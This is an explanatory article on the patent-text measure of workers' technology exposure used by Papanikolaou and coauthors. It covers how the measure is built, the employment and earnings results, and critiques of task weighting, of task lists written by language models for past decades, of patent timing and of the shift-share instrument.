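# Criticisms and limits of Dimitris Papanikolaou's patent-based measure of workers' exposure to technology

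## How the measure works and what its authors conclude from it

Technology exposure is an estimate of how closely an occupation's tasks match the technologies patented in a given period. Dimitris Papanikolaou, a financial economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and several co-authors compute it by comparing the text of patents with written descriptions of each occupation's tasks. To learn which workers gained or lost from new technology, they then relate exposure to later changes in employment and earnings.

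The measure exists in more than one version, and a criticism of one does not always apply to the others. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023; revised November 2025) links exposure to the Social Security earnings records of individual US workers from 1981 to 2016. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach back to 1850 and relates exposure to census counts of employment in each occupation. This two-century study appeared in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, a journal that prints discussants' comments alongside the paper. Its economic model comes from a third study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025), which examines AI at the firm level using résumés and job postings.

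### Why exposure should vary over time

Economists have usually scored occupations by how routine they are. A routine task is one that can be written down as repeatable instructions, so a machine or a program could in principle carry it out. Since an influential 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, many studies have used the routine share of a job to measure its vulnerability to automation. That share indicates how much of the job machines could take over, regardless of whether anyone had invented those machines yet.

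For example, a fixed routine score for order-fulfillment clerks is the same in 1985 as in 1998. But Kogan and colleagues find that patents resembling the clerks' routine work surged in the 1990s, as companies developed automatic processing of retail orders. The clerks' hourly wages then fell by about 20 percent relative to other clerical occupations.

Letting scores vary also helps statistically, because the effect of a fixed score is hard to separate from the effects of an occupation's other lasting traits, such as a long decline in demand unrelated to machines. If exposure also differs by industry and year, a researcher can compare people in the same occupation and year whose industries produced different inventions. Michael Webb had already matched patents with job tasks in a 2020 paper on robots, software and AI, but his scores did not vary over time.

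### The construction in the worker-level study

Kogan and colleagues began with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government catalogue of what each job involves. They used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to classify each task as routine or non-routine, and it labeled about 62 percent of tasks routine. To check the labels, they compared each occupation's share of routine tasks with an established index of routine work by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor and found a correlation of 81 percent. The rest of their analysis assumes that a technology resembling an occupation's routine tasks is labor-saving, meaning it does the task in place of a worker, and that a technology resembling the non-routine tasks is labor-augmenting, meaning it makes the worker more productive. They write that whether this assumption is appropriate is "ultimately an empirical question."

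Most patents change little, so the authors then kept only breakthrough patents, following a method that Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy published in 2021. A patent counts as a breakthrough if it ranks in the top 10 percent on a score that combines its difference from earlier patents with its similarity to later ones. In the worker-level study, "later" means the following five years, so the measure in this form can identify a breakthrough only in hindsight.

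To compare a patent with a job, the authors turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They took ready-made embeddings of single words and averaged them over the whole document, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that document and rare in others. Each occupation has two such texts, its routine tasks and its non-routine tasks. The authors then computed the cosine similarity between each breakthrough patent and each of the two texts:

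similarity = (X · Y) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

X and Y are the two embeddings. The numerator multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The closer the result is to 1, the more nearly the embeddings point in the same direction.

Patents have grown longer and more technical over the decades, so the authors subtracted each year's average from the raw similarity scores. They then set every patent–occupation pair below the 80th percentile to zero because they considered weak similarity to be noise. They rescaled the rest so that a pair exactly at the 80th percentile scores 0 and the closest pair scores 1.

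Some of the resulting matches are plausible. Two patents for automated parking payment are closest to the routine tasks of parking lot attendants, and a patent for estimating construction costs is closest to the non-routine tasks of architects.

Last, the authors added up the scores by occupation, industry and year:

ξ(k, o, t) = θ(o) × log(1 + Σ ρ(o, b))

Here ξ is the exposure of workers in industry k and occupation o in year t. ρ(o, b) is the cleaned similarity between occupation o and breakthrough patent b, and Σ sums over all breakthrough patents that the patent office issued in year t to firms in industry k. θ(o) is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine. The authors repeat the calculation for non-routine tasks, using the non-routine share and the non-routine similarities. They take the logarithm because the sums are very uneven. Just under half of all occupation–industry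 pairs have no breakthrough patents in a given year, while some have a great many. They add 1 so that the logarithm is defined, and equals zero, for pairs with no breakthrough patents.

In an invented example, 70 percent of an insurance clerk's tasks are routine, and insurers receive three breakthrough patents this year. After the yearly adjustment, the patents' similarities to the clerk's routine tasks are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. The 80th percentile is 0.10 and the highest similarity anywhere is 0.60. The third patent falls below the cutoff and contributes zero. The first becomes (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.6, and the second becomes 0.2. The sum is 0.8, the natural logarithm of 1.8 is about 0.59, and multiplying by 0.7 gives a labor-saving exposure of about 0.41. If the sum were ten times larger, at 8, exposure would be about 1.54, less than four times as much. A clerk with the same duties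 in an industry whose firms received no breakthrough patents would score zero.

The formula assigns each patent to the industry of the firm that owns it. An accounting program patented by a software company therefore adds to the exposure of clerks in the software industry, but not to that of clerks in the banks that buy the program.

Kogan and colleagues conclude from this measure that exposure to labor-saving technology lowers workers' earnings. They also conclude that exposure to labor-augmenting technology raises total pay in an occupation, but not the pay of every worker already in it.

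### What the two-century study changes

A study that starts in 1850 cannot rely on the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which dates only from 1939, and a job title that survives for a century may cover quite different work at the start and end of that period. Liu and colleagues therefore had a version of GPT-4o with web search write a task list for every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, except 1890, for which no census microdata exist. The lists contain 84,393 entries, about fourteen per occupation in each decade. One entry for airplane mechanics in 1950 is to diagnose mechanical or hydraulic failures. How far these lists can be trusted is disputed, especially for the nineteenth century.

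The authors used all patents, and limited the set to breakthroughs only in a separate test of causation. Because the scanned text of old patents varies in quality, they had a second language model write a short summary of each one, covering what the invention does, what is new in it and how a producer of the time could use it. They then made embeddings of the summaries and of the individual tasks. This let them compare a patent with a single task, whereas the worker-level study compared it with all the routine or all the non-routine tasks in a job.

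The cutoff is stricter and the scoring simpler. A task counts as exposed to a patent if their similarity exceeds the 95th percentile for that decade's tasks, and as not exposed otherwise. The exposure of task j over the H years after the start of decade T is the share of patents that clear the bar:

Exposure(j) = (number of patents issued from T to T + H with similarity above the 95th percentile) / (number of all patents issued from T to T + H)

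Because this is a share, it does not change if all patenting doubles. The authors say they measure the direction of invention in a decade, not its intensity. In the worker-level formula, by contrast, more patents mean more exposure. The two-century version also gives an occupation the same score in every industry, and its baseline does not separate routine from non-routine tasks.

Two statistics then summarize each occupation. With J tasks in the occupation,

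Mean exposure = (1/J) × Σ Exposure(j)

Exposure concentration = (1/J) × Σ (Exposure(j) − Mean exposure)²

Mean exposure is the simple average of exposure across an occupation's tasks, and exposure concentration is the variance. Suppose two occupations have four tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 6 percent, so the mean is 6 percent and the concentration is zero. In the second, one task has an exposure of 24 percent and the rest have none, so the mean is still 6 percent but the concentration is 0.0108. Both calculations give every task the same weight. Under the authors' theory, tasks should be weighted by their importance, but no historical data on importance exist.

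The reason to keep the variance comes from the model. An automatic telephone exchange takes over nearly everything an operator does, and demand for operators collapses. A tool that files expense reports takes over one small part of an academic economist's job, and the economist spends the time on research. In the model, the growth of employment N in an occupation is approximately

Δ log N ≈ ζ η₁ m + (ζ / 2β) η₂² C + spillovers

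where m and C are the mean and the concentration of technological improvement across tasks, ζ is the responsiveness of labor supply to pay, and β is larger the harder it is for workers to move their hours between tasks. The sign of η₁ depends on two elasticities of substitution, that is, on how readily one input replaces another when its relative price falls. If capital replaces labor within a task more readily than one occupation's output replaces another's, η₁ is negative and mean exposure reduces employment. The coefficient η₂ enters as a square, so concentration can only help.

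### The employment result

Liu and colleagues regressed each occupation's employment growth on its mean exposure and concentration, using 3,212 observations, each covering one occupation in one decade. An increase of one standard deviation in mean exposure is associated with employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over ten years. With mean exposure held constant, the same increase in concentration is associated with growth 6 to 7 points higher. Both signs are consistent with the model. Over twenty years, growth is roughly 21 to 22 points lower for mean exposure and 9 to 13 points higher for concentration.

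The regression compares occupations within the same decade, so it shows that exposed occupations grew more slowly than others. It cannot show whether technology reduced employment as a whole, as the authors acknowledge. The headline figure also describes an unusual case, in which mean exposure rises but concentration does not. The two tend to rise together, and an occupation that gains one standard deviation of both would lose about 6 or 7 points on balance. When the authors leave concentration out of the regression, the estimated loss from mean exposure is only about 6 to 8 points, which is probably the better guide for a typical exposed occupation.

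Exposure also explains little of the change in any one occupation's employment. The standard deviation of employment growth is about 75 percent per decade, and in the simplest specification the two statistics account for about 2 percent of the variation within decades. The evidence is weakest for the period from 1880 to 1920, when the estimates are close to zero. The authors offer several possible reasons, including mass immigration, inconsistent census categories and technologies that may have helped workers more than they replaced them. They base the rest of their analysis on the years after 1910, so the firmer findings cover a little over one century.

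The census also records industries for that later period. The authors get smaller coefficients when they compare occupations within broad sectors, with growth about 8 points lower for mean exposure and 4 to 5 points higher for concentration. They also find that employment grows faster in all of an industry's occupations when patenting relevant to that industry speeds up.

Papanikolaou and his coauthors conclude more broadly from this evidence that technology over the last century shifted demand toward occupations with more educated, better-paid and more often female workers. Between 1910 and 2020, employment grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster in the most educated fifth of occupations than in the least educated fifth. Exposure and industry patenting together predict 1.1 points of that gap, or about a third. That is much more than the 2 percent for single occupations, partly because the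 peculiarities of individual jobs average out in large groups. But the authors estimated the coefficients decade by decade on the same employment changes they were trying to explain, so the one-third measures fit rather than forecasting success.

### The case for patents, and the objections

Liu and colleagues grant that the patent record is incomplete, since not every invention is patentable and many patents come to nothing. They use it because, they argue, it tracks technological change consistently back to the mid-nineteenth century. Surveys of robots or software cover a few recent decades, whereas patent text lets the authors put the Bessemer steel process, the sewing machine and e-commerce on one scale.

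A second attraction of the measure is its breadth. Much research on automation concerns industrial robots, and Kogan and colleagues cite an estimate that robots make up less than 0.3 percent of total spending on equipment, with the investment concentrated in a few industries. Patents also cover office technology. Matching patents to workers' tasks gives different results from counting patents. In the two-century data, chemicals and electronics account for many patents but little exposure between 1920 and 1980, while mechanization accounts for far more exposure than its share of patents.

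The text also makes it possible to measure exposure for narrower groups of workers. Earlier researchers who sorted patents into automation and everything else could relate them only to broad groups, such as all production workers or all workers in a region. The worker-level study follows narrowly defined occupations in narrowly defined industries, so it can control for whatever happened to an industry or an occupation as a whole in a given year.

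The authors support this with examples, most of which are persuasive. Automatic telephone exchanges match telephone operators, the refrigerator matches dealers in ice, and a machine for making window glass matches glassworks operatives, whose trade it largely destroyed. A less persuasive example is the spindle of the mechanical cotton picker, which matches textile weavers even though the machine did the work of field workers.

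That example leads to the most basic objection, which Liu and colleagues concede: a patent that closely matches a task may describe a technology that helps the worker or one that replaces the worker. In the Brookings discussion of the two-century study, the economists John Haltiwanger and Katharine Abraham objected that decades can pass between an invention and its effect on jobs, and Papanikolaou agreed that patents do not capture this diffusion. In both studies, Papanikolaou and his coauthors raise the possibility that labor market conditions steer invention, in which case exposure would not be the cause of the changes that follow it. They address this with a shift-share instrument, which predicts exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology. William Kerr, a discussant of the two-century study, doubts that its task-based projection for AI can identify the most threatened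 occupations once engineers combine AI with robots, and the study includes its own caveats about that projection.

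## Does similar wording show that a technology replaces workers?

Liu and colleagues discuss a patent for a calculating machine. Their method matches it to one of the tasks of accountants and auditors, preparing balance sheets and profit and loss statements from ledger figures. The machine may have replaced accountants by doing arithmetic they had done by hand, or it may have made each accountant more productive. The similarity score would be the same either way, because the two embeddings are close due to both texts being about totaling figures in accounts, and the calculation does not measure whether the work still needs a person.

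The paper gives the machine as an example of a technology that could plausibly complement labor. Its next paragraph lists a later patent, for a system that manages financial accounts, among the labor-saving ones. That patent also matches accountants and auditors. Both classifications may be right, but they rely on the authors' own knowledge of what the inventions did, because the scores do not separate the two cases.

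Reading the patents more closely would not fully show whether a technology replaces workers, because demand also affects the outcome. In both the worker-level model and the two-century model, the effect on workers depends on how readily capital replaces labor compared with how much demand grows when the work becomes cheaper. A calculating machine that does much of the arithmetic could still raise demand for accountants if cheaper bookkeeping leads businesses to keep far more accounts.

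### From one measure to two

Papanikolaou and his coauthors changed their description of what the measure captures. In a July 2022 draft of the worker-level study, they wrote that it "primarily identifies labor-saving innovations." By August 2022 they described it as capturing a mixture of labor-saving and labor-augmenting technologies, and in 2023 they replaced the single measure with two. The later two-century study again uses a single measure for its main results, so the objection applies to it more directly.

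The split in the worker-level study depends on GPT-4's labels. Their close correlation with the Acemoglu–Autor index shows that GPT-4 identified routine occupations much as an established source does, but it does not test the assumption that technology resembling routine tasks is labor-saving. Kogan and colleagues reason that capital can take over a routine task but can only help a person perform a non-routine one. This is plausible as a tendency, but a better tool can also speed up routine work that a person still has to do.

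A second split divides tasks by how much experience they require. GPT-4 classed about 61 percent of tasks as needing little experience. At the level of occupations, its labels had a correlation of 85 percent with an official ranking of how much preparation jobs require. The earnings results were similar to those from the first split. However, about 81 percent of the routine tasks were also low-experience, and about 70 percent of the non-routine tasks were high-experience. This puts roughly three-quarters of all tasks on the same side of both splits, so the second largely repeats the first.

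In a 2023 paper, Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann instead used patent text to identify automation technologies. Their label describes the invention itself, so it does not depend on an assumption about the tasks the invention resembles. But a single label for each patent cannot show that an invention affects two occupations differently. Kogan and colleagues give the example of a patented process for copying genetic material. It is closest to the non-routine tasks of biochemists and to the routine tasks of laboratory technicians, so their method counts it as labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for technicians.

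David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who is also one of Papanikolaou's coauthors, built a measure of labor-augmenting technology from the job descriptions that people wrote in on census forms. They used it to study the origins of new kinds of work, which a fixed list of existing tasks leaves out.

Some cases remain ambiguous even with two measures. A patent for automated loan processing resembles both the routine and the non-routine tasks of loan officers, so it adds to both kinds of exposure in the formula. Papanikolaou and his coauthors say it is not obvious whether such a technology replaces or helps loan officers overall.

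### What the outcomes can confirm

Kogan and colleagues first compared the two measures with total wages in each combination of occupation and industry. Moving from median to 90th-percentile exposure to labor-saving technology is associated with 4.6 percent lower total wages after a decade, while the same increase in exposure to labor-augmenting technology is associated with 9.1 percent higher total wages. Employment accounts for most of both differences. For labor-saving technology, employment is 2.7 to 3.9 percent lower and average earnings are 0.7 to 1.7 percent lower. For labor-augmenting technology, the change in average earnings is not statistically significant.

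Papanikolaou and his coauthors write that the employment response "validates our interpretation" of the two measures. This is a fair test in one respect, because GPT-4 labeled the tasks from their descriptions, without using the employment figures, and the estimates could have come out with the wrong signs. But if a falling wage bill is the evidence that these technologies are labor-saving, it cannot also be independent evidence that labor-saving technologies reduce the wage bill. The estimates show only that an occupation's wage bill tends to fall when new patents resemble its routine tasks and to rise when they resemble its non-routine tasks.

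An average effect is also weak evidence about individual patents. Liu and colleagues similarly take the negative coefficient on mean exposure in the two-century results as a strong sign that their measure identifies technologies that substitute for labor. That is reasonable for the average effect, but the coefficient would also be negative if a few technologies eliminated many jobs while a larger number helped workers slightly.

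Individual workers' earnings further complicate the labels, because both labor-saving and labor-augmenting exposure go with lower earnings for incumbents, the people already working in an exposed occupation and industry. Moving from median to 90th-percentile labor-saving exposure goes with earnings 2.2 to 2.9 percent lower over the next five years. For labor-augmenting exposure, earnings are 1 to 1.7 percent lower, although this estimate is less certain.

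Kogan and colleagues explain this by skill displacement. A new tool can raise demand for an occupation while making some of its current workers' skills obsolete. Consistent with this, they find that people who enter an occupation more exposed to labor-augmenting technology earn 2.4 to 4.1 percent more relative to what similar incumbents earned before. They urge caution about this result because they can identify entrants only imprecisely and because people choose which jobs to enter. With skill displacement added to their model, labor-augmenting technology can either raise or lower the average incumbent's earnings, so those earnings can no longer be used to test whether a technology is correctly labeled labor-augmenting.

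The two kinds of technology differ in which workers lose. Losses from labor-augmenting technology are close to zero for workers aged 25 to 35 and larger for older workers. Workers paid less than the median for their occupation and industry lose essentially nothing from it, while those in the top 5 percent lose 4.6 percent. Losses from labor-saving technology vary little with age or relative pay. The way tasks are labeled does not build in this contrast, so the contrast is probably better evidence than the signs alone that the two measures capture different things.

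The results of the two-century study are a reason not to apply the labels from one era to another. Liu and colleagues split mean exposure into the parts from manual, cognitive and interpersonal tasks. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout the period after 1910, and exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear relation to employment. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job growth in 1910–1970 and with job decline in 1960–2020. Both results are statistically significant over ten years. Over twenty years the signs are the same, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level once the authors control for concentration.

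The same kind of textual match was therefore associated with opposite outcomes in the two periods. The authors conclude that earlier technology complemented cognitive work and that software later replaced some of it, probably the routine part. If so, the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks might hold in both periods, and the outcomes might differ because inventors targeted different kinds of cognitive tasks. The authors could check this by labeling the cognitive tasks in both periods as routine or non-routine and estimating the effects separately. Until then, the worker-level results support the labels only for the decades that study covers, which begin in 1981.

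### When one job becomes twelve tasks

Even if every task were labeled correctly, the two-century study would still have to combine the tasks into a measure for each occupation. The economist Christina Patterson (2025), in *Discussion of “Technology and Labor Markets”*, argued that the way the study does this could change the meaning of its result on concentration. The study gives every task on an occupation's list equal weight, and the lists are of similar length for jobs as different as tollbooth operator and dentist.

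She argued that the language model reaches that length by splitting core tasks into fragments. A technology that destroys the core of a job then looks spread across many tasks, while one that affects a single minor duty looks concentrated. In the paper's explanation, employment held up under concentrated exposure because workers moved their time to other tasks. Her alternative is that the technology spared the core task, which could have kept employment up even if nobody moved any time. She thought both explanations were probably partly right.

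Her example was a telephone operator in 1920. ChatGPT gave her twelve tasks, and she identified five of them as parts of a single core task, connecting and managing calls by hand. When she asked for weights, it gave these five 80 percent of the job:

| Core task | Weight |
|---|---|
| Answer local calls and connect callers | 30% |
| Connect long-distance calls by plugging in cords | 20% |
| Watch the switchboard lights | 15% |
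| Disconnect calls | 10% |
| Ring subscribers' phones | 5% |

The other seven tasks, such as logging long-distance calls and giving directory assistance, make up the remaining 20 percent or so. Suppose that an automatic exchange fully exposes the five core tasks, each with a score of 1, and leaves the other seven at 0. The two ways of counting then give:

Unweighted: mean = 5/12 ≈ 0.42, variance = (5/12) × (7/12) ≈ 0.24

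Weighted: mean = 0.80, variance = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

The example strongly supports one part of Patterson's objection, because equal weights make the operator's exposure look about half as large as it was. But the example does not support her claim that a technology affecting a core task will produce low concentration. The unweighted variance is higher than the weighted variance and close to 0.25, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1.

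The regression also holds the mean fixed, so the relevant comparison is between technologies with the same measured mean. If a technology fully exposed five of the operator's minor tasks instead, the unweighted mean and variance would still be 0.42 and 0.24, although those tasks make up less than a fifth of the job. When each task is either fully exposed or not exposed at all, concentration is the same whichever five tasks the technology affects, so it cannot be used to tell whether the core tasks were spared.

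Her alternative is possible when exposure varies by degree, as it does in the actual data. Suppose one technology gives each of the five core tasks a score of 0.2, and another gives a score of 1 to logging long-distance calls, which is 7 percent of the job. The unweighted mean is 0.083 for both. The variance is about 0.01 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the second looks much more concentrated. But its weighted mean is only 0.07, against 0.16 for the first. Employment could hold up better under the second technology simply because it affects less of the job.

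This holds only if concentrated exposure falls mostly on minor tasks. If the one fully exposed task were answering local calls, the unweighted figures would be the same, but the weighted mean would be 0.30. Patterson therefore identifies an ambiguity in the concentration result but doesn't show that her reading is right.

A robustness check by Liu and colleagues adds to the doubt. When they control for the share of manual and cognitive tasks in each occupation, the estimated benefit of concentration drops from at least 6 percentage points to between about 2.5 and 4 and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. They acknowledge that concentration may partly reflect differences between broad types of task. The estimates for mean exposure also shrink, and not all remain significant, but all stay negative.

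In the discussion printed with the paper, coauthor Lawrence Schmidt responded to Patterson by suggesting that splitting a task into several entries might supply weights implicitly, since an important task would appear on the list more often. The telephone example partly supports this. If the list had one entry for the core task and seven for the others, the unweighted mean would be only 1/8, or about 0.13. Splitting the core task into five entries raises it to 0.42, which is closer to 0.80 but still far below it. However, Schmidt and his coauthors asked the language model for tasks that were "conceptually distinct" and free of duplicates. The more closely the model followed those instructions, the less implicit weighting there would be.

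Papanikolaou replied that the firm-level AI study had found similar results with task weights from O\*NET, the US government's current database of occupations. This is the best evidence that weights may not matter much, but it covers only recent jobs and one technology. For earlier periods, Patterson had proposed using a language model to generate weights. Papanikolaou and Schmidt both doubted that current models produce reliable numbers, so the weights in Patterson's example may also be unreliable.

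The worker-level study has a milder version of the same problem. Its model requires the share of a worker's pay that comes from routine tasks. The study has no data on pay by task, so it uses the share of tasks that are routine, which again gives a minor duty the same weight as a major one.

### Can a language model describe work in 1880?

Kerr warned that the language model used to write the two-century study's task lists may project present-day information onto the past. A model trained on accounts of how a trade was mechanized might describe the earlier job in terms of the machines that followed. The match between patents and tasks would then partly reflect hindsight. In his slides on the paper by Liu and colleagues, Kerr listed "time leakage/circularity" among his concerns and said he worried most about the data for the 1800s.

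The sources the model listed for its answers raise some concern. For firemen in 1940, it listed a municipal report from that year, but also Wikipedia and two present-day job postings. One of the resulting tasks, taking part in regular drills to maintain skills and physical fitness, would suit a firefighter today equally well. For airplane mechanics in 1950, it listed a fourth edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* revised in 1949, but the fourth edition dates from 1977.

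Liu and colleagues checked the task lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 against official descriptions from about the same time. They averaged the embeddings of each occupation's tasks and compared the result with the official text for that occupation and, as a placebo, for another occupation chosen at random. The lists were much closer to the text for the right occupation. This rules out gross errors, but even a modern description of a fireman would resemble the 1939 entry for firemen more than the entry for an unrelated job. A harder test would check whether the 1940 list for an occupation is closer to its 1939 description than to later ones. Averaging can also hide mistakes in individual tasks, and concentration depends on individual tasks.

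The authors also had two other language models write the lists, and repeated the analysis with each. The table gives the estimated change in employment growth over ten years, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure and then in concentration:

| Model that wrote the lists | 1850–1920 | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search (main version) | −8.8 / +3.3 | −15.4 / +12.4 | −15.0 / +4.3 |
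| GPT-4o without web search | −6.6 / +4.6 | −14.7 / +24.3 | −14.6 / +7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +1.5 / −2.9 | −7.2 / +5.8 | −13.8 / +5.2 |

For 1960–2020, the choice of model makes little difference to mean exposure. For 1910–1970, the signs agree, but the estimate for concentration is about four times as large with one model as with another. For 1850–1920, even the signs differ, although the Llama estimates for that period are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most of the analysis rests on the years after 1910, which limits the effect of this disagreement. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they learned from much of the same text and could be biased by the same hindsight.

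Kerr proposed a further check, in which people or a second model would examine a list and identify the task that looks most out of place for 1880. Abraham suggested telling the model to ignore the official descriptions when it writes lists for recent decades, and then comparing its lists with those descriptions. If they matched well, there would be more reason to trust the model for the years before 1940. Papanikolaou agreed that validation was important, but cautioned that the model does not always follow instructions and that it is hard to know which sources it uses. That makes Abraham's test difficult to carry out with a model that can search the web. Kerr's human graders would avoid this problem, because historians could judge a random sample of the lists against records from the time.

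## Do patents show when technology arrives, and did it cause the losses?

Even a correct match between a patent and a task does not show when the technology reached the people doing that task. In the discussion printed with the study by Liu and colleagues, John Haltiwanger gave the example of the barcode. Its inventors received a patent in 1952, but it took several decades to transform retail work. Katharine Abraham pointed to the electrification of factories and noted that firms often have to invest heavily before they can use a new technology. Patterson writes that automatic telephone exchanges were patented in the 1890s and adopted between 1910 and 1950.

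The two-century study's main regression relates a decade's patents to employment growth in the same decade. The barcode patent therefore counts toward exposure in the 1950s, although barcodes affected retail jobs in later decades. Random timing errors like this would weaken the estimates. But mean exposure has a correlation of about 90 percent from one decade to the next, so the regression can identify the right occupations while linking their job losses to the wrong decade's inventions. Inventors also keep patenting improvements, which narrows the gap between patenting and adoption. For example, the two telephone exchange patents that Liu and colleagues cite date from 1915 and 1922, well into the period of adoption.

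The worker-level study has the same weakness. Kogan and colleagues write that they "lack direct data on adoption" and that their dates could be too early or too late. A firm may use its invention before the patent office grants the patent, or other firms may take years to adopt it. The median wait between application and grant was three years for their breakthrough patents. They date each patent by its grant and accept that the errors smooth out changes in exposure. Exposure therefore rarely jumps at a clear date, so researchers cannot simply compare workers just before and just after a technology arrives.

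The measure can get the industry wrong as well as the date, because the worker-level formula credits a patent to the industry of the firm that owns it rather than the industries that use it. As a check, Kogan and colleagues used official input–output tables to spread patents over the industries that buy from the owner's industry, and found similar results. This makes the problem less worrying, but the tables record all of an industry's sales and don't show who bought the patented product.

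### What patents leave out

The measure misses inventions that are never patented. Lawrence Schmidt, a co-author of the study, acknowledged in the Brookings discussion that many advances in AI cannot be patented. This omission would matter little if unpatented inventions affected the same occupations as patented ones, but patent data cannot show whether they do.

William Kerr raised a different problem, which better patent coverage would not fix. The inventions that matter most to a coal miner's job may be solar panels and batteries, because they compete with coal. Their patents do not resemble anything a miner does, so they add almost nothing to the miner's measured exposure. Kerr also recommended adding data from outside the patent system, though he granted that this is much easier to suggest than to do.

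On diffusion, Papanikolaou replied that the alternatives to patents, such as companies' annual filings and their calls with investors, are also imprecise. Liu and colleagues have some indirect evidence on delay. They kept exposure to ten years of patents fixed, controlled for exposure in the previous decade, and measured employment growth over increasingly long periods. The estimated effects grew as the periods lengthened and leveled off after about five decades, with wide margins of error. Liu and colleagues conclude that their main estimates understate the full effect. Slow adoption would produce this pattern, but so would an occupation's long decline for unrelated reasons.

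The firm-level AI study measures adoption more directly than patents do. Hampole, Papanikolaou and their coauthors used workers' résumés and firms' job postings from the 2010s to identify which firms were adopting AI. To isolate its effect, they used differences in firms' earlier hiring practices. As in the two-century study, demand fell for occupations with high mean exposure, and concentrated exposure offset part of the fall. Schmidt said in the Brookings discussion that the gains from this first wave of AI appeared large enough to offset the direct displacement. The study gives better evidence on timing than patents can, but it covers one technology over a short period, so it can't show when firms adopted earlier technologies such as the barcode or the electric motor.

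### Why exposed jobs might have declined anyway

Suppose farm workers leave for better-paid jobs in cities. Farmers who cannot find enough workers will pay more for harvesting machines, so inventors develop and patent them. Farm employment then falls while patents resembling farm work increase, and a researcher using a simple regression would wrongly attribute the whole decline to the machines. Kogan and colleagues describe a similar risk for earnings, because inventors might target workers who are temporarily overpaid and whose pay would have fallen back anyway.

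Slow trends can also create a misleading correlation. If imports or changing tastes shrink an occupation over fifty years, and its tasks resemble new patents throughout, exposure will appear to predict the decline in every decade.

Both studies offer some evidence against these explanations. Kogan and colleagues tested whether workers' wage growth over five years predicted their exposure two to five years later, and found almost no relationship. By contrast, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that automation patents respond to wages. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from that paper's narrower definition of automation and its focus on Europe, where wages are less flexible. However, their own test would miss inventors who respond to an expected shortage of workers before it raises pay.

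The worker-level study controls for yearly changes in each occupation, so a general decline in clerical work, for example, could not explain its results. The two-century study has no such control, so slow trends are a more serious problem for it. When Liu and colleagues control for an occupation's employment growth in the previous decade, the ten-year estimate for mean exposure shrinks only from −13.2 to −11.6 percentage points. This suggests that the losses did not simply continue an earlier decline, although one decade's growth is a noisy measure of an occupation's long-run trend.

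### How the instrument works

To address the remaining doubt, both studies use a shift-share instrument, which replaces actual exposure with a prediction meant to be free of current labor market conditions. The method builds on a 2016 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and Kerr about how inventions in one field lead to inventions in another. Kerr also discussed the two-century study.

In that study, the first step predicts how many patents each technology class will receive. For class c in year t, the predictor is

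λ(c, t, τ) = Σ Ω(c′→c, t, τ) × I(c′, t − τ)

The sum runs over every other class c′, which leaves out class c's own breakthroughs. I is the share of patents in class c′ that were breakthroughs τ years earlier, and Ω is the average textual similarity between the two classes' patents. The average of λ over lags of 5 to 20 years is used to predict patent counts. For example, breakthroughs in information storage predict later patents in computing, and breakthroughs in railways predict later patents in road vehicles.

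The second step measures how often patents in each class matched a task in the previous decade. The third combines the two:

Z(j) = Σ α(j, c) × (predicted patents in class c / all patents)

Here α(j, c) is the fraction of class c's patents from the previous decade that matched task j. Suppose a bookkeeping task matched 10 percent of computing patents, 1 percent of chemical patents and none in other classes. If computing's predicted share of all patents is 20 percent and chemicals' is 30 percent, the instrument is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.023. If earlier breakthroughs in information storage raise computing's predicted share to 30 percent, the instrument rises to 0.033. The authors then take the mean and variance across an occupation's tasks, as they do for actual exposure.

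The worker-level version predicts breakthrough patents only, and calculates the matches separately for each industry and for routine and non-routine tasks.

The instrument is valid only if the earlier breakthroughs are unrelated to labor market conditions in the occupations that the later patents affect, and if they influence employment only through measured exposure. The first condition could fail if a long boom in office work encouraged inventions in storage first and in computing later. The second could fail if better storage changed clerical work directly, without any further computing patent.

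### What the matching estimates show

The ten-year estimate for mean exposure is nearly the same in the ordinary regression (−13.2 points) and with the instrument (−13.5). Liu and colleagues infer that inventors' responses to labor scarcity are unlikely to explain their results. The worker-level estimates are also similar with and without the instrument, although the instrumented effect of labor-augmenting technology on incumbents' earnings is not statistically significant in the most demanding specification.

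This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instrument uses the same text links as the measure. If the predicted mix of patents were the same as the previous decade's actual mix, Z would equal the task's exposure to that decade's patents. In the bookkeeping example, if computing actually made up 18 percent of the previous decade's patents and chemicals 30 percent, that earlier exposure would be 0.021, compared with 0.023 for the instrument.

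Since exposure changes slowly, an instrument so close to past exposure will predict current exposure extremely well. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, is 6,606, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. However, a strong instrument can still be invalid. Using older links helps rule out a sudden labor shortage that prompts new inventions within the decade, but a trend lasting several decades could affect both the old links and current employment. The instrument also does not correct persistent matching errors. If patents for cotton-picking spindles wrongly match textile weavers in one decade, similar patents may do so in the next.

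*Bartik Instruments* (Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift, 2020) shows that a shift-share design can identify a causal effect if the shares are unrelated to other causes of the outcome. That is hard to believe for the patent-based measure, because the shares reflect what kind of work people do. For example, weavers' tasks resemble textile-machinery patents, but weavers also face competition from imported cloth.

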